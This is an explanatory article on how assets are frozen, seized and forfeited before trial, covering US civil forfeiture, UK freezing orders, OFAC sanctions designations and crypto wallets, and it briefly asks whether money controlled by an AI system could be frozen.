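# How assets are frozen before trial, and whether an AI system's money could be frozen

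## What a freeze does and who carries it out

An asset freeze is an order or act that stops people from moving or spending property but does not change who owns it. Governments freeze the property of sanctioned people and suspected criminals, and financial regulators freeze the accounts of firms they suspect of fraud. Private claimants ask courts for freezes when they fear a defendant will empty their accounts before judgment. In each case the freeze comes before anyone has proved wrongdoing, and often before the owner knows about it.

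Civil forfeiture, a lawsuit against the property itself, is the oldest of these tools and grew out of customs law. The United States has frozen assets under sanctions laws since 1917. In 1975 English courts began granting injunctions against the disposal of assets, and regulators gained their own emergency powers in the same decade. Since 2018 courts and governments have issued similar orders against unnamed thieves, software and digital tokens.

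### One bank balance, frozen, seized and forfeited

News reports use "frozen", "seized" and "confiscated" almost interchangeably, but they have different legal meanings. *Asset Recovery Guidance and Best Practices* (2025), a handbook from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, gives the standard definitions. To freeze property is to prohibit its transfer, conversion or movement. To seize it is to impose the same prohibition and also take possession or control. The owner keeps title in both cases. An earlier FATF paper defines forfeiture, which FATF calls confiscation, as a transfer of ownership to the state, after which the former holder loses all rights in the property.

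Lewis Brisbois' *Biden Administration Sends Cash from Russian Oligarch Konstantin Malofeyev’s U.S.-Based Bank Account* (2024), a law firm's account of the case, uses court filings to trace about $5.4 million belonging to Malofeyev, a Russian businessman. On 19 December 2014 the US Treasury put him on its sanctions list over Russia's annexation of Crimea, and from then on American banks had to block any of his property that they held. The Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), describes blocked property as frozen, "not seized". The blocked person still owns the property but may not use it without OFAC's permission. Malofeyev's money ended up at Sunflower Bank in Denver, in an account headed "OFAC Blocked Account" with a misspelling of his name.

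In April 2022, the US authorities seized the balance from the Denver bank. VOA called this a confiscation, though no court had yet ended Malofeyev's ownership. Prosecutors sued for forfeiture that November, alleging that he had tried to transfer the money to a business partner in breach of the sanctions. He did not contest the claim, as Cohen reported for Reuters, so the prosecutors asked for a default judgment on 2 February 2023, and the court granted it the same day. The judgment gave the United States ownership of the money, and the U.S. Department of Justice passed it to the State Department for reconstruction in Ukraine.

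The forfeiture came more than eight years after the sanctions listing, and this was an easy case because no one contested it in court. By then the same task force had seized other oligarchs' assets, including a $300 million yacht, but had not yet won a forfeiture order for any of them.

### Why the freeze comes before the trial

In England and Wales, civil claims above the small-claims level took a median of 55.9 weeks to reach trial in April to June 2026, according to Ministry of Justice figures in the Law Gazette. A bank customer can send money abroad in seconds, so a defendant can empty an account long before trial. A claimant who then wins may be able to collect little, and a prosecutor with a forfeiture order faces the same problem. Authorities very rarely manage to confiscate assets that they did not first freeze or seize, according to FATF. Even with powers to freeze and seize assets,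 most countries recover little of what criminals hold; FATF (2025) rates more than 80% of jurisdictions at low or moderate effectiveness in recovering criminal assets.

Even a fast freeze can fail if the suspect hears about the application and moves the money first. FATF's standards therefore require countries to allow the first application to be made without notice (ex parte), meaning the judge hears only the side asking for the order. The owner can challenge the order afterwards.

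Even a signed order may have no practical effect for hours or days. Police may have to travel to the asset, or the bank may have closed for the weekend. FATF advises keeping the order secret until every asset it names is secure. Some countries have nearly eliminated this delay. Courts in Brazil, for example, may be able to send an order straight to the bank and confirm the freeze in near real time.

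When a court order would take too long, officials can sometimes act first. More than 100 countries already had a power to suspend suspicious transactions when FATF made it an international standard in late 2023. Latvia's financial intelligence unit, the agency that receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions, can freeze assets for 40 days, and for another 45 if it identifies property that could be confiscated and refers the case to investigators. The unit froze more than €1.5 billion between 2018 and 2023, and investigators and prosecutors later seized 98% of the money. That is a high rate of follow-through between agencies, but it doesn't show how much of the money a court would have found to be criminal.

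The times given here for a freeze start when an authority or a claimant decides to act. They exclude the time it takes to detect the wrongdoing, which a faster freezing power does not shorten. A company may notice a theft within minutes but an embezzlement only after years.

### Inside a bank or exchange

A court nearly always freezes assets by ordering a custodian not to move them. A custodian is a bank, broker or exchange that holds assets for someone else and can refuse to move them. The assets stay with the custodian during the freeze. It obeys the court against its customer's wishes because it faces penalties if it does not.

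FFIEC's *Office of Foreign Assets Control*, a chapter of the manual that US bank examiners use, describes how banks apply American sanctions. When the Treasury publishes a new name, the bank loads the updated list into screening software, which compares it with the names of customers and of the parties to payments. The more capable programs also look for near matches, since one person's name may have several spellings in English.

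An alert from the software is only a possible match. OFAC's *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* warns that programs flag some transactions with no connection to a sanctioned person, and that a human has to check. Staff compare what they know about the customer with the list entry, which often gives an address, nationality, passport number and place of birth. A shared surname alone does not count as a match under OFAC's checklist.

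If the match is confirmed, the bank blocks the property. Blocked funds go into a separate account that earns interest at a commercial rate, and they stay there until the Treasury takes the person off the list, ends the sanctions programme or licenses a release. The bank may not send back payments that arrive later; it has to accept them and put them in the blocked account. If the sanctions forbid a payment but no blocked person has an interest in it, the bank rejects it. The bank reports the blocking to OFAC within 10 business days. It also sends OFAC copies of the supporting papers, such as the transfer instructions, and an annual report on any property it still holds.

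A court order against one suspect can spare the bank most of this searching. FATF recommends that such orders state the account names and numbers, the asset's location, the prohibited actions and the penalty for disobeying. Staff then only have to find the account and lock it. Some courts issue much wider orders that cover "all assets" of a named person. These include property that is discovered later, but the custodian has to work out what belongs to whom.

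That can be hard, as Malofeyev's case also shows. Prosecutors alleged that he had used a Seychelles shell company, Investment Market Group Limited, to invest about $10 million in a Texas bank that later merged into Sunflower. No software would have matched the company's name with his. The Texas bank did connect the company with Malofeyev and reported it to OFAC, but a Russian lawyer falsely claimed that the company had passed to an unrelated owner.

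A claimant can serve a freezing order on a cryptocurrency exchange much as on a bank, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2022). The exchange may be able to identify the customer, but it may also have very little information about them. Binance, one of the largest exchanges, once let customers open basic accounts and make some transactions without submitting identity information.

### Addresses, keys and issuers

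Digital tokens do not need a custodian, and without one there is no branch office where a court officer could deliver an order. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and a wallet address is a public identifier on it, like an account number that anyone can look up. Each ordinary address has a private key, which is a long secret number. Whoever has the key can send the tokens at that address, because the network checks the digital signature the key produces, not who is using the key.

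A freezing order to a crypto exchange works because customers generally leave their keys with the exchange and hold only a balance on its books. An owner who keeps the key personally is much harder to stop. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, the only sure method is to use the key to move the tokens to a separate escrow account, and the owner has to supply that key. English courts can punish a refusal as contempt. That threat has some effect on a businessman with a house in London, but very little on a fraudster nobody can find.

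Police who find a key during a search can use it themselves, but they have to be quick. A copy of a key works as well as the original, so FATF warns that taking the suspect's phone or laptop is not enough, because an accomplice elsewhere may be able to empty the wallet. It recommends transferring the tokens to a wallet under government control, which it classes as a seizure. If officers lack the training to recognise and secure a wallet, the opportunity may close "often within minutes", according to FATF guidance quoted by the trade news service AML Intelligence. For money in a bank account, FATF generally prefers a freeze, because the bank can be trusted to hold it.

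Some tokens are created by a company, called the issuer, which may keep the power to disable them in any wallet. This is common among stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Bitcoin has no issuer, so no company can disable it in the wallet of an owner who refuses to give up the key. Investigators can still follow its movements on the public ledger, and an owner who wants to turn bitcoin into ordinary money will often send it through an exchange, which can be ordered to freeze it.

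### Four questions and the standards of proof

Freezing tools differ in how fast they act, what evidence they need, who or what the order must name, and who carries it out. Speed and evidence are linked. According to FATF, a short restraint can rest on thin evidence, but a longer one interferes more with the owner's rights and so calls for stronger proof and closer scrutiny. Where officials may freeze or seize property without a court order, the law usually provides for judicial review within 1 to 14 days, with an upper limit of about 30 days.

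A standard of proof is the amount of evidence the law requires. The lowest standard relevant here is reasonable suspicion, which requires specific facts that would make a sensible person suspect a link to crime, even if an innocent explanation is still quite possible. For example, if a week-old bank account receives forty payments from strangers and sends each one abroad within an hour, that pattern could justify suspending the next transfer.

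Probable cause, the American standard for a seizure warrant, means a fair probability that the property is connected to a crime. The police might meet this standard once two of the senders report that they paid for an investment that did not exist and bank records show that their money went into the account.

English courts require a claimant to show a "good arguable case" before they grant a freezing injunction. The claim needs real substance but may have a less than even chance of success. This test measures the strength of a lawsuit, so it can't be ranked exactly against probable cause. One of the victims could meet the English test with the sales messages and proof of payment, before the account holder has responded.

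At trial, the same victim has to prove the fraud on the balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. This means that the judge, after also hearing the account holder's side, must find that the fraud more likely than not took place. A criminal conviction requires a higher standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The standard can also vary with the kind of property. To seize a watch or a car as tainted property, an Australian officer with a search warrant must believe on reasonable grounds that it is tainted, but for cryptocurrency reasonable suspicion is enough. FATF explains that officers may need to analyse a digital asset after seizing it to establish whether it is tainted, and that the asset could disappear if they waited.

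Software can store and use a private key, so an AI system could control money in this way. The law does not recognise such a system as a legal person, meaning a human or organisation that can own property, sue and be sued. Could any existing tool freeze the system's money when there is no owner to name in an order and there may be no custodian to carry it out?

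## Lawsuits against the property itself: civil forfeiture from customs law to 2026

Civil forfeiture can go ahead without an owner because the government sues the property. In *United States v. Three Hundred Fifty Chests of Tea* (1827), a Supreme Court customs case, the defendant was the tea. Lawyers call this an action in rem, or "against a thing". English law had a similar but older custom, the deodand, under which the Crown took an object that had caused a death, such as a runaway cart. But American forfeiture descends more directly from English statutes that allowed ships and goods to be confiscated for breaches of trade law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Crime and Forfeiture* (2015).

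Suing the cargo let an American court hear a case even when the owner lived overseas, beyond its power. The court's authority came from its control of the goods, which were in an American harbour. An owner could come forward to defend them, but if nobody did, the court could still decide who kept them.

### The brig *Palmyra*

In August 1822 the American warship USS *Grampus* fired on the armed brig *Palmyra* on the high seas, killing one man and wounding six, and captured it. The *Palmyra* was a privateer, a private ship commissioned by the King of Spain to attack his enemies, and its crew had plundered two other vessels. An 1819 act of Congress let the navy capture ships that had committed "piratical aggression" and let courts condemn and sell them, so the government sued the brig in Charleston.

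The brig's defenders objected that no one on board had been convicted of piracy. They had a loose precedent in the common law, under which a felon's goods went to the Crown only on conviction, and the Crown had to produce the record of the conviction to claim them.

Justice Joseph Story, writing for the Supreme Court in *The Palmyra* (1827), answered that forfeitures created by statute had never required a conviction. "The thing is here primarily considered as the offender," he wrote, so the case against the ship did not depend on any case against a person. He also pointed out that Congress had provided no personal punishment for the acts of aggression in question. If forfeiture had required a conviction, no court could ever have condemned a ship under the act.

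The owners still got their ship back. The justices divided on whether the facts justified forfeiture, which left the lower court's acquittal of the brig in place. But they agreed to cancel the $10,288.58 in damages the lower court had awarded for the capture, because the navy had strong probable cause. American courts still cite the opinion, most recently in March 2026. Today the defendant may be a bank balance or digital tokens, as in the forfeiture action over tokens stolen from Binance in October 2026.

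### From seizure to trial in the United States

The main federal rules are in two sections of the criminal code, 981 and 983. Suppose FBI agents trace $200,000 from fraud victims to an account at a bank in Ohio. Under section 981, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, they can ask a federal judge for a seizure warrant. The judge issues it like a search warrant, on probable cause and without notice to the account holder. The judge can sit in any district where the government could bring the forfeiture case, even outside Ohio. The statute sets no waiting period, so a judge can sign the warrant on the day the agents apply. Agents can also seize property without a warrant in some situations, such as when they have probable cause and find cash during a lawful arrest.

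The alternative is a restraining order, which can leave the money at the bank. Under section 983, also in govinfo's *Title 18*, a judge can grant one without notice before the government sues. The government must show probable cause and a risk that notice would put the property out of reach. This order expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side consents to an extension. A longer order before the lawsuit requires notice, a hearing and stronger evidence. Once the government files its complaint, which starts the lawsuit, the court can restrain the property while the case continues.

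If a foreign country has arrested or charged someone, prosecutors can have that person's American property restrained for 30 days without yet having probable cause, while they wait for evidence that would establish it.

| Step | Time limit | Evidence or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Restraining order without notice, before a complaint | Lasts up to 14 days | Probable cause, and a risk that notice would jeopardise the property |
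| Restraining order without notice after a foreign arrest or charge | Lasts up to 30 days | Grounds to believe that the suspect has forfeitable property in the United States |
| Restraining order after notice and a hearing, before a complaint | Lasts up to 90 days | Substantial probability that the government will win, a risk of losing the property, and a need that outweighs the hardship |
| Seizing agency notifies interested people | Within 60 days of seizure, or 90 if state or local police made it | None |
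| Owner files a claim with the agency | Deadline at least 35 days after the agency mails its letter | Sworn statement of an interest in the property |
| Government files a complaint in court | Within 90 days of the claim | Facts that support forfeiture |
| Owner files a claim in court | Within 30 days of service of the complaint | Statement of an interest in the property |
| Owner answers the complaint | Within 20 days of the court claim | None |
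| Trial | No fixed date | Preponderance of the evidence |

If everyone in the Ohio case takes the full time allowed and the agency sets the earliest permitted deadline in its letter, the owner's claim arrives on day 95, the complaint on day 185 and the answer on day 235. The trial may be much later. The court must pause the lawsuit if exchanging evidence would harm a related criminal investigation, and a claimant who is under investigation can also ask for a pause.

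An agency that sends its notice late must return the property, though it can start again. If prosecutors miss the complaint deadline and have not secured an indictment that covers the property, the government must release it and cannot bring another civil forfeiture case against it over the same offence. If nobody files a claim, the agency can declare the property forfeited without going before a judge.

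Most of these protections come from the Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act of 2000. Before the Act, the government only had to show probable cause at trial, and the owner then had to prove that the property was not forfeitable. Congress moved the burden to the government and raised the standard to a preponderance of the evidence. It also stopped agencies from requiring claimants to post a bond to cover costs. But the Act does not cover forfeitures under the Tariff Act or the main sanctions statutes. If customs officers seize an importer's tea under the Tariff Act today, the importer cannot rely on the new burden of proof.

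Owners can ask for their property back during the case if losing it causes substantial hardship, such as forcing a business to close. The rule excludes cash and electronic funds unless they are the assets of a legitimate business, so a private person's seized savings generally stay with the government until the case ends.

### British orders for accounts and crypto wallets

British police can freeze an account on weaker evidence than American agents usually need, and for much longer. Since January 2018 the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 has allowed them to apply to a magistrates' court, or to a sheriff in Scotland, for an account freezing order. The court needs only reasonable grounds to suspect that the money came from unlawful conduct or that someone intends to use it for that purpose. It can hear the application without notifying the account holder if notice would make forfeiture harder, and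 the order can last up to two years.

This order fits poorly with FATF's principle that a longer restraint should require stronger proof. After hearing only the government, an American court can generally freeze property for 14 days on probable cause, while a British court can freeze an account for two years on suspicion. The account holder may ask the court at any time to change or cancel the order, and the court can release money for living expenses or to keep a business running, but this only helps owners who can afford to apply.

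Since 26 April 2024 British courts have also been able to make crypto wallet freezing orders. The test, the court and the normal maximum of two years are the same. The order works only on a wallet administered by a service provider with a connection to the United Kingdom, because the provider has to carry it out. If the owner keeps the private key, the police have separate powers to seize a device or a written recovery phrase (the list of words that can recreate a key) and to move the tokens into their own wallet.

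To take the money permanently, the police must prove to the court, on the balance of probabilities, that it came from unlawful conduct or that someone intended to use it for such conduct. If the money is in a bank account, they can send a forfeiture notice instead. If nobody objects within the notice period of at least 30 days, the state takes the money without a hearing.

### The link to a crime

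An American court can order forfeiture without knowing who committed the crime, but the government must prove that a crime occurred and that the property is connected to it in the way the statute requires. For most frauds, the property must be proceeds of the offence or traceable to them. The rule for money laundering is wider and covers any property involved in the illegal transaction. The rule for terrorism is wider still and lets the government pursue all the assets of anyone who plans or carries out an attack, whatever their source. It remains unsettled whether an AI system acting alone could commit the underlying crime.

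These differences affect what agents can take. Karen Seifert directs the Scam Center Strike Force, a US team that pursues crypto fraud. In March 2026 she told Congress that prosecutors could not seize a website as an instrument of fraud unless they also showed money laundering, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Strike Force Counts What It Freezes* (2026). If the government seeks property because it was used in a crime, it must prove a "substantial connection" between the property and the crime. A van a dealer used for deliveries would probably meet this test, but a watch the dealer was wearing would not.

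Money is hard to trace because one dollar in an account looks like any other. For cash, bank deposits and precious metals, Congress lets the government take identical property from the same place or account if the original is gone, provided it sues within a year of the offence. This rule doesn't cover tokens in a private wallet, so prosecutors need to trace them through the blockchain or use another rule.

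The government's claim to the property dates from the crime, even if officials discover the crime years later. The Supreme Court ruled this way in an early case over coffee that traders had imported in breach of an embargo. In its opinion, published by Justia, the Court admitted that the rule could cause hardship, but noted that without it an offender could defeat the forfeiture by selling the goods.

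Congress has since softened that rule for owners who can prove they are innocent. A buyer can keep the property if they paid for it and had no reasonable cause to believe it was subject to forfeiture. Someone who already owned it at the time of the crime can keep it if they did not know about the conduct, or if they did everything they reasonably could to stop it once they found out. Warning the police and withdrawing permission to use a car would count. People who lend their names to an account but do not control it do not qualify as owners, and neither do creditors with only a general claim for money.

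### Hearings before and after a seizure

How soon an owner gets a hearing depends on whether the property can be moved. In 1985 police found about 89 pounds of marijuana in James Daniel Good's house in Hawaii. More than four years later, federal prosecutors obtained a warrant to seize the house and land without notifying him, and told his tenants to pay their rent to the US Marshal. The Supreme Court held by 5 votes to 4 in *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993) that the government must normally give notice and a hearing before it seizes land or a house, since the owner cannot move either one out of reach before the hearing.

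In the 2000 Act, Congress built on the ruling with two protections that apply to land but not to money. Agents generally cannot seize land before a court has ordered its forfeiture. In an emergency they can seize it without notice, but the owner must get a prompt hearing afterwards, as PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §985* explains.

Halima Culley and Lena Sutton asked the Supreme Court for a smaller protection for cars. Each had lent her car to someone whom Alabama police then arrested over drugs, and the police kept the cars while the state sued for forfeiture. The women argued for a quick hearing after the seizure, rather than one before it, at which a judge would decide whether the police could hold the cars until trial. Both won their cars back as innocent owners, but it took more than a year.

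In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the Constitution requires a timely forfeiture hearing but no separate preliminary one. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion relied partly on history, because legislatures had allowed the government to hold seized goods without a preliminary hearing since the country's founding. He also reasoned that a judge can find probable cause to detain an arrested suspect without hearing the suspect's side, and that the Constitution does not give a seized car more protection than a person.

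An owner can still argue that the main hearing is taking too long. A court considers the length of the delay, the reason for it, whether the owner asserted their rights and whether the delay harmed them. The ABA Journal's *No separate hearing required when police seize cars loaned to drivers* reports that the majority thought Culley and Sutton were really asking for a faster trial. But the test for delay gives an owner little help in the first weeks, when they most need a car to get to work.

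Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but wrote a concurrence, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, questioning whether modern civil forfeiture is compatible with due process. States can also add their own protections (Febus, Azadian and Duffy, 2024, *High Court Ruling Leaves Chance For Civil Forfeiture Reform*).

### Owners who give up and agencies that keep the money

Many owners never reach the stage at issue in *Culley*. The Institute for Justice (2024), a public-interest law firm that campaigns against civil forfeiture, predicted that cases would "languish for months or years" after the ruling. Its 2020 study *Policing for Profit* found that the median cash forfeiture averaged $1,276 across 21 states with usable records. A lawyer can easily cost more. Federal courts can appoint a lawyer for an owner who cannot afford one, but only if the owner already has appointed counsel in a related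 criminal case or stands to lose their main home. An owner who gives up may lose the money without a judge looking at the evidence.

Critics also object to where the money goes. Section 981 allows the US Attorney General to keep forfeited property or share it with state and local police who took part in the seizure, and no court can review how it is shared. Critics worry that police will choose cases for the value of the property and spend less time on crimes that bring in nothing. Such rewards date back at least to the early nineteenth century, when a customs collector argued before the Supreme Court that he was entitled to half of a forfeiture.

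Defenders reply that a criminal trial is often impossible because the suspect is abroad or unknown, and that forfeited money can go to victims. The 2000 Act also makes the government pay the legal fees of a claimant who substantially wins. These arguments are persuasive when a fraud ring has moved money overseas, but they do less to justify holding the car of an Alabama woman whom the police could have phoned.

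### What the Scam Center Strike Force has "restrained"

The Strike Force illustrates the case for forfeiture. The Justice Department launched it in November 2025 against crypto investment frauds run from Southeast Asia, often from compounds that use forced labour. Few of the people running these frauds will stand trial in Washington, but American prosecutors can sometimes seize their tokens.

The Scam Center Strike Force's freezes and seizures had passed $580 million by 26 February 2026, according to the IRS's *D.C. Scam Center Strike Force seizures of cryptocurrency from Chinese transnational criminals* (2026). In September it restrained $52 million in one day, according to the Justice Department's *Scam Center Strike Force Conducts Seizures of Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace* (2026). The total reached $1,006,460,156.82 on 27 October, and the Justice Department's *Scam Center Strike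 Force* page later put it at $1,082,260,156.82. The last two totals differ by exactly $75.8 million, so the amounts added between them are probably rounded estimates.

"Restrained" means that the holder cannot move the tokens. *The US Has Frozen Nearly $1 Billion in Scam Crypto* (Stone, 2026) explains that the government usually has to win a forfeiture case before it can pay victims, and must then identify them through a separate process called remission. The total does not show how far each case has got. In February the prosecutors' office described it as money "frozen, seized, and forfeited", which covers everything from a temporary hold to a change of ownership. It is also unclear whether the total includes seizures from before the launch, according to Bureaucracy Times.

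FBI Director Kash Patel gave a much larger figure in a Justice Department (2026) announcement on 24 November, saying that the bureau's own operation against scam centres had seized nearly $17 billion. Most of that could come from one case. In October 2025 prosecutors in Brooklyn sued for the forfeiture of about 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion, which they linked to Chen Zhi, chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group. The Strike Force's total does not include that case, and Patel did not say whether his figure does.

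Some reports have treated frozen money as if victims already had it. One television news service ran a headline saying more than $800 million had gone back to victims, while another version of the same story said the money was frozen. Seifert listed the amount of cryptocurrency seized among the team's measures of success, but mentioned returning money to victims only as a goal. Americans reported $11.4 billion in crypto fraud losses for 2025, so even the full restrained total would cover less than a tenth of that year's losses.

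An executive order of March 2026 gave the Attorney General 90 days to recommend a programme for returning such money to victims. Bureaucracy Times had found no public recommendation by 4 December, six months after the deadline.

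## Sanctions designations that take effect at once, from 1917 to 2026

A designation is a government's decision to put a person or body on a sanctions list, which freezes their property at once. The US Treasury can freeze a fraudster's bank balance this way by adding the owner's name to a public list. It doesn't have to ask a judge or show that anyone broke a criminal law, but it needs a name and a foreign connection. American prosecutors usually need a judge's warrant to seize the same balance, and they must prove a crime to keep it if the seizure is challenged.

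### From enemy states to named individuals

In 1917, after the United States joined the war against Germany, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which let the president stop trade with enemy countries and freeze their American assets. In 1933, Congress extended the act to any national emergency the president declared. In December 1941, eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, it gave the president broader powers to take over, use and sell foreign-owned property, according to notes in the U.S. Code.

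By the 1970s presidents were using these emergency powers for routine government business, according to *Checking the President's Sanctions Powers* (Boyle, 2021), written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Congress confined the 1917 act to wartime and in 1977 passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) for peacetime. Before using IEEPA, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. A House committee expected such emergencies to be "rare and brief". The emergency declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force when Boyle wrote. By then, presidents had declared 71 emergencies since 1976 and had relied mainly on IEEPA for 65 of them.

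The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* lets the president confiscate foreign property only when the United States is in an armed conflict or has been attacked. Otherwise the owner keeps title, so prosecutors needed a separate forfeiture case to take Malofeyev's money.

For years presidents used IEEPA only against countries and their governments. Bill Clinton was the first to use it against private individuals and groups, starting in 1995 with terrorists who threatened the Middle East peace process and with Colombian drug traffickers. UN Security Council Resolution 1267, adopted in October 1999, obliged all member states to freeze the Taliban's funds, and the Council later extended the freeze to Osama bin Laden and al-Qaida. A UN committee kept the list of names. Resolution 1373, adopted weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, required states to freeze terrorists'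 assets "without delay" but left each government to decide whom to name.

President George W. Bush signed an order that let the Treasury impose sanctions on supporters of terrorism, including Americans. Allen's *Due Process Boundaries of U.S. Economic Sanctions* reports that by late 2022 the U.S. sanctions list was longer than those of the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United Nations combined. Sanctions can also reach a state's assets. In 2022 the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves.

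### How a name gets onto the list

A designation starts with an executive order that describes a category of people. For example, the order behind the *Global Magnitsky Sanctions Regulations* (eCFR, 2024) covers foreigners responsible for serious human rights abuse, corrupt officials, and people who give either group material support. An order can name its first targets in an annex or leave the choice to OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office.

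OFAC's staff then build a file on each candidate, using reports from American agencies, foreign governments, UN expert panels and public sources (Chachko, 2019, *Due Process Is in the Details*). The file may include newspaper articles and hearsay, which a trial judge would often exclude. A memorandum sets out how the evidence fits the order's criteria. Other departments comment on the proposal, and lawyers check that the evidence is legally sufficient.

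According to Boyle, OFAC officials ask whether their own evidence gives them a "reasonable basis" to determine that the target meets the criteria. The target has no chance to answer that evidence, and no judge reviews it beforehand.

Once the decision is final, OFAC adds the name to its Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List and publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. It normally also issues a press release that briefly explains its reasons. The target may learn of the freeze from the same announcement as the banks.

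### What changes on publication

The freeze binds every "US person". Boyle explains that OFAC uses this term for American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, everyone inside the United States, and American companies, including their foreign branches. A bank in Ohio and its London branch must both freeze the target's accounts. The freeze also affects many foreign companies, because dollar payments often pass through an American bank even when neither the sender nor the recipient is in the United States.

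Under the Magnitsky regulations, the freeze on a newly designated person begins with actual notice or publication in the Federal Register, whichever comes first. For people named in the annex to the original order, it began at 12:01 a.m. on 21 December 2017, the day after the order's date. Any later transfer of the property is void unless OFAC licenses or excuses it. A creditor who wins a lawsuit against the target also needs a licence to collect from the frozen account. A company's property is also frozen if blocked people together own at least half of the company, even if it is not on the list itself.

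A bank that lets a prohibited payment through may owe a civil penalty even if it made an honest mistake. The maximum is the larger of twice the transaction's value and a fixed sum, which Boyle gave as $311,562 in 2021. Someone who breaks the rules wilfully can go to prison for up to 20 years. IEEPA also protects people from lawsuits over anything they do in good faith to comply with it. Banks therefore have good reason to freeze doubtful payments, and Boyle reports that they often block more than the law requires.

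OFAC can publish a name without knowing where the property is. Banks then search their own records and report what they have blocked. This is a large advantage over a seizure warrant, which usually requires investigators to find the account first.

### The months before publication

A sanctions designation freezes assets immediately, but OFAC first needs time to build a file. It doesn't publish how long this usually takes, so the best evidence comes from individual cases.

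On 28 October 2026 the U.S. Department of the Treasury sanctioned ten people and one organisation over schemes that place North Korean computer workers in foreign companies under false identities, according to its *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*. North Korea takes most of the workers' wages to fund its weapons programmes. Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity Over North Korean IT Worker* (2026), citing the Treasury's release, reports that one of the ten, Kim Hyo Dong, had been moving money since at least December 2023, and that a Russian, Ilya Boykov, had been converting cryptocurrency for a North Korean company since 2024.

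Kim had thus been active for nearly three years before the freeze, but American officials may not have heard of him until partway through that time. The entries in OFAC's *North Korea Designations; Democratic Republic of the Congo-related Designations* (2026) give a better clue to how quickly OFAC worked. Four of them cite passports that North Korea issued on 1 September 2025, so OFAC was still adding to those files less than 14 months before it published the names.

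Officials can work much faster under political pressure, though the evidence may be weaker. After the attacks of September 2001, the White House and the Treasury wanted a major designation every four weeks. According to the commission that investigated the attacks, Treasury officials later acknowledged that the evidence for some early designations had been "quite weak". Garad Jama, a naturalised American, spent nine months on the list. He couldn't get a job at first, and OFAC did not answer his requests for relief until he sued. It eventually removed him for lack of evidence.

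A designation is therefore quick when the government already has a file on the target, but OFAC has nothing to publish about a thief nobody has heard of.

### Blocking first and investigating afterwards

Congress partly closed this gap in October 2001, when the Patriot Act added a power to "block during the pendency of an investigation". This power, known as a block pending investigation, lets the Treasury freeze a target's property while officials decide whether to designate the target. The freeze has the same effect on the property as a designation, and the law sets no deadline for finishing the investigation.

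OFAC can also use this power on a single account. OFAC's *Updating Provisions Related to Blocking and Other Actions Related to Specific Property* (2024) explains that the agency may send an order directly to the bank holding the property, so that the owner can't move the property before a designation. OFAC doesn't have to publish the order in the Federal Register. It can notify the owner or require the bank to do so.

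The same rule describes an order to block property that secretly belongs to someone already on the list. If OFAC had known who was behind Malofeyev's Seychelles company, it could have told the Texas bank to block the company's investment, whatever the Russian lawyer claimed about who owned the company.

On 19 February 2006 OFAC froze all the property of KindHearts, a charity in Toledo, Ohio, including about $1 million in bank accounts, while it investigated whether the charity supported the Palestinian group Hamas. Federal agents searched the charity's headquarters and took its records the same day. KindHearts had consulted the Treasury about how to avoid funding terrorists and had adopted the department's voluntary guidelines for charities.

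KindHearts' lawyer wrote to OFAC in April 2006 and got no reply for more than a year. In May 2007 OFAC announced a provisional finding that the charity qualified for designation. The agency enclosed 35 unclassified documents and a three-page summary of the secret evidence, but did not explain the specific charges. KindHearts sent back 28 pages of argument and 1,369 pages of evidence, trying to guess what it had to disprove. OFAC never responded, and later said it had "misplaced" the submission.

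In *KindHearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. v. Geithner* (2009), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio had to decide whether the freeze was a "seizure" under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures. The government argued that it was not, because the charity still owned its money. It added that no court had required a warrant for an economic block in the nearly 100 years since the 1917 act, and that judges should defer to the president in foreign affairs.

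Chief Judge James Carr rejected all three arguments. He reasoned that ownership matters if someone claims the government has taken property for public use, but a seizure requires only interference with possession. Another court had pointed out that holding a traveller's luggage for 90 minutes was enough. The government had long frozen assets without warrants, but the earlier cases had mostly concerned foreign governments and their nationals, and nobody in them had raised the Fourth Amendment. He added that deference to the president did not remove an Ohio corporation's constitutional rights.

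Carr ruled that OFAC should have had probable cause and a judge's warrant before freezing KindHearts' assets. He also found that it had given the charity too little notice and opportunity to respond. But he rejected the claim that every block pending investigation violates due process, so OFAC kept the power to freeze assets while it investigates.

Courts in Washington, D.C. had earlier decided that such freezes were not seizures. The federal appeals court for the western states later took KindHearts' view in a case about an Oregon charity, Al Haramain. The government objected in that case that it couldn't describe assets in a warrant before banks had found them. Boyle describes two solutions the court suggested. OFAC could freeze the money under an emergency exception, or a judge could issue a warrant that leaves the list of assets blank until the banks report. Either would let the government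 freeze assets almost as quickly. The government got search warrants for KindHearts' offices on the day of the freeze, so getting one for the bank accounts does not look impossible.

### What a court reviews after the freeze

These rulings help Americans and others with substantial ties to the United States. Most people on the list are foreigners without such ties, who generally cannot rely on the Constitution. They can still sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agency actions.

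Under that act, a judge asks whether OFAC's decision was "arbitrary and capricious" and whether substantial evidence supports it. Substantial evidence means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, even if another reasonable person would disagree. This is a lower standard than the balance of probabilities. The judge works from the file that OFAC compiled and does not hear witnesses or decide independently what happened.

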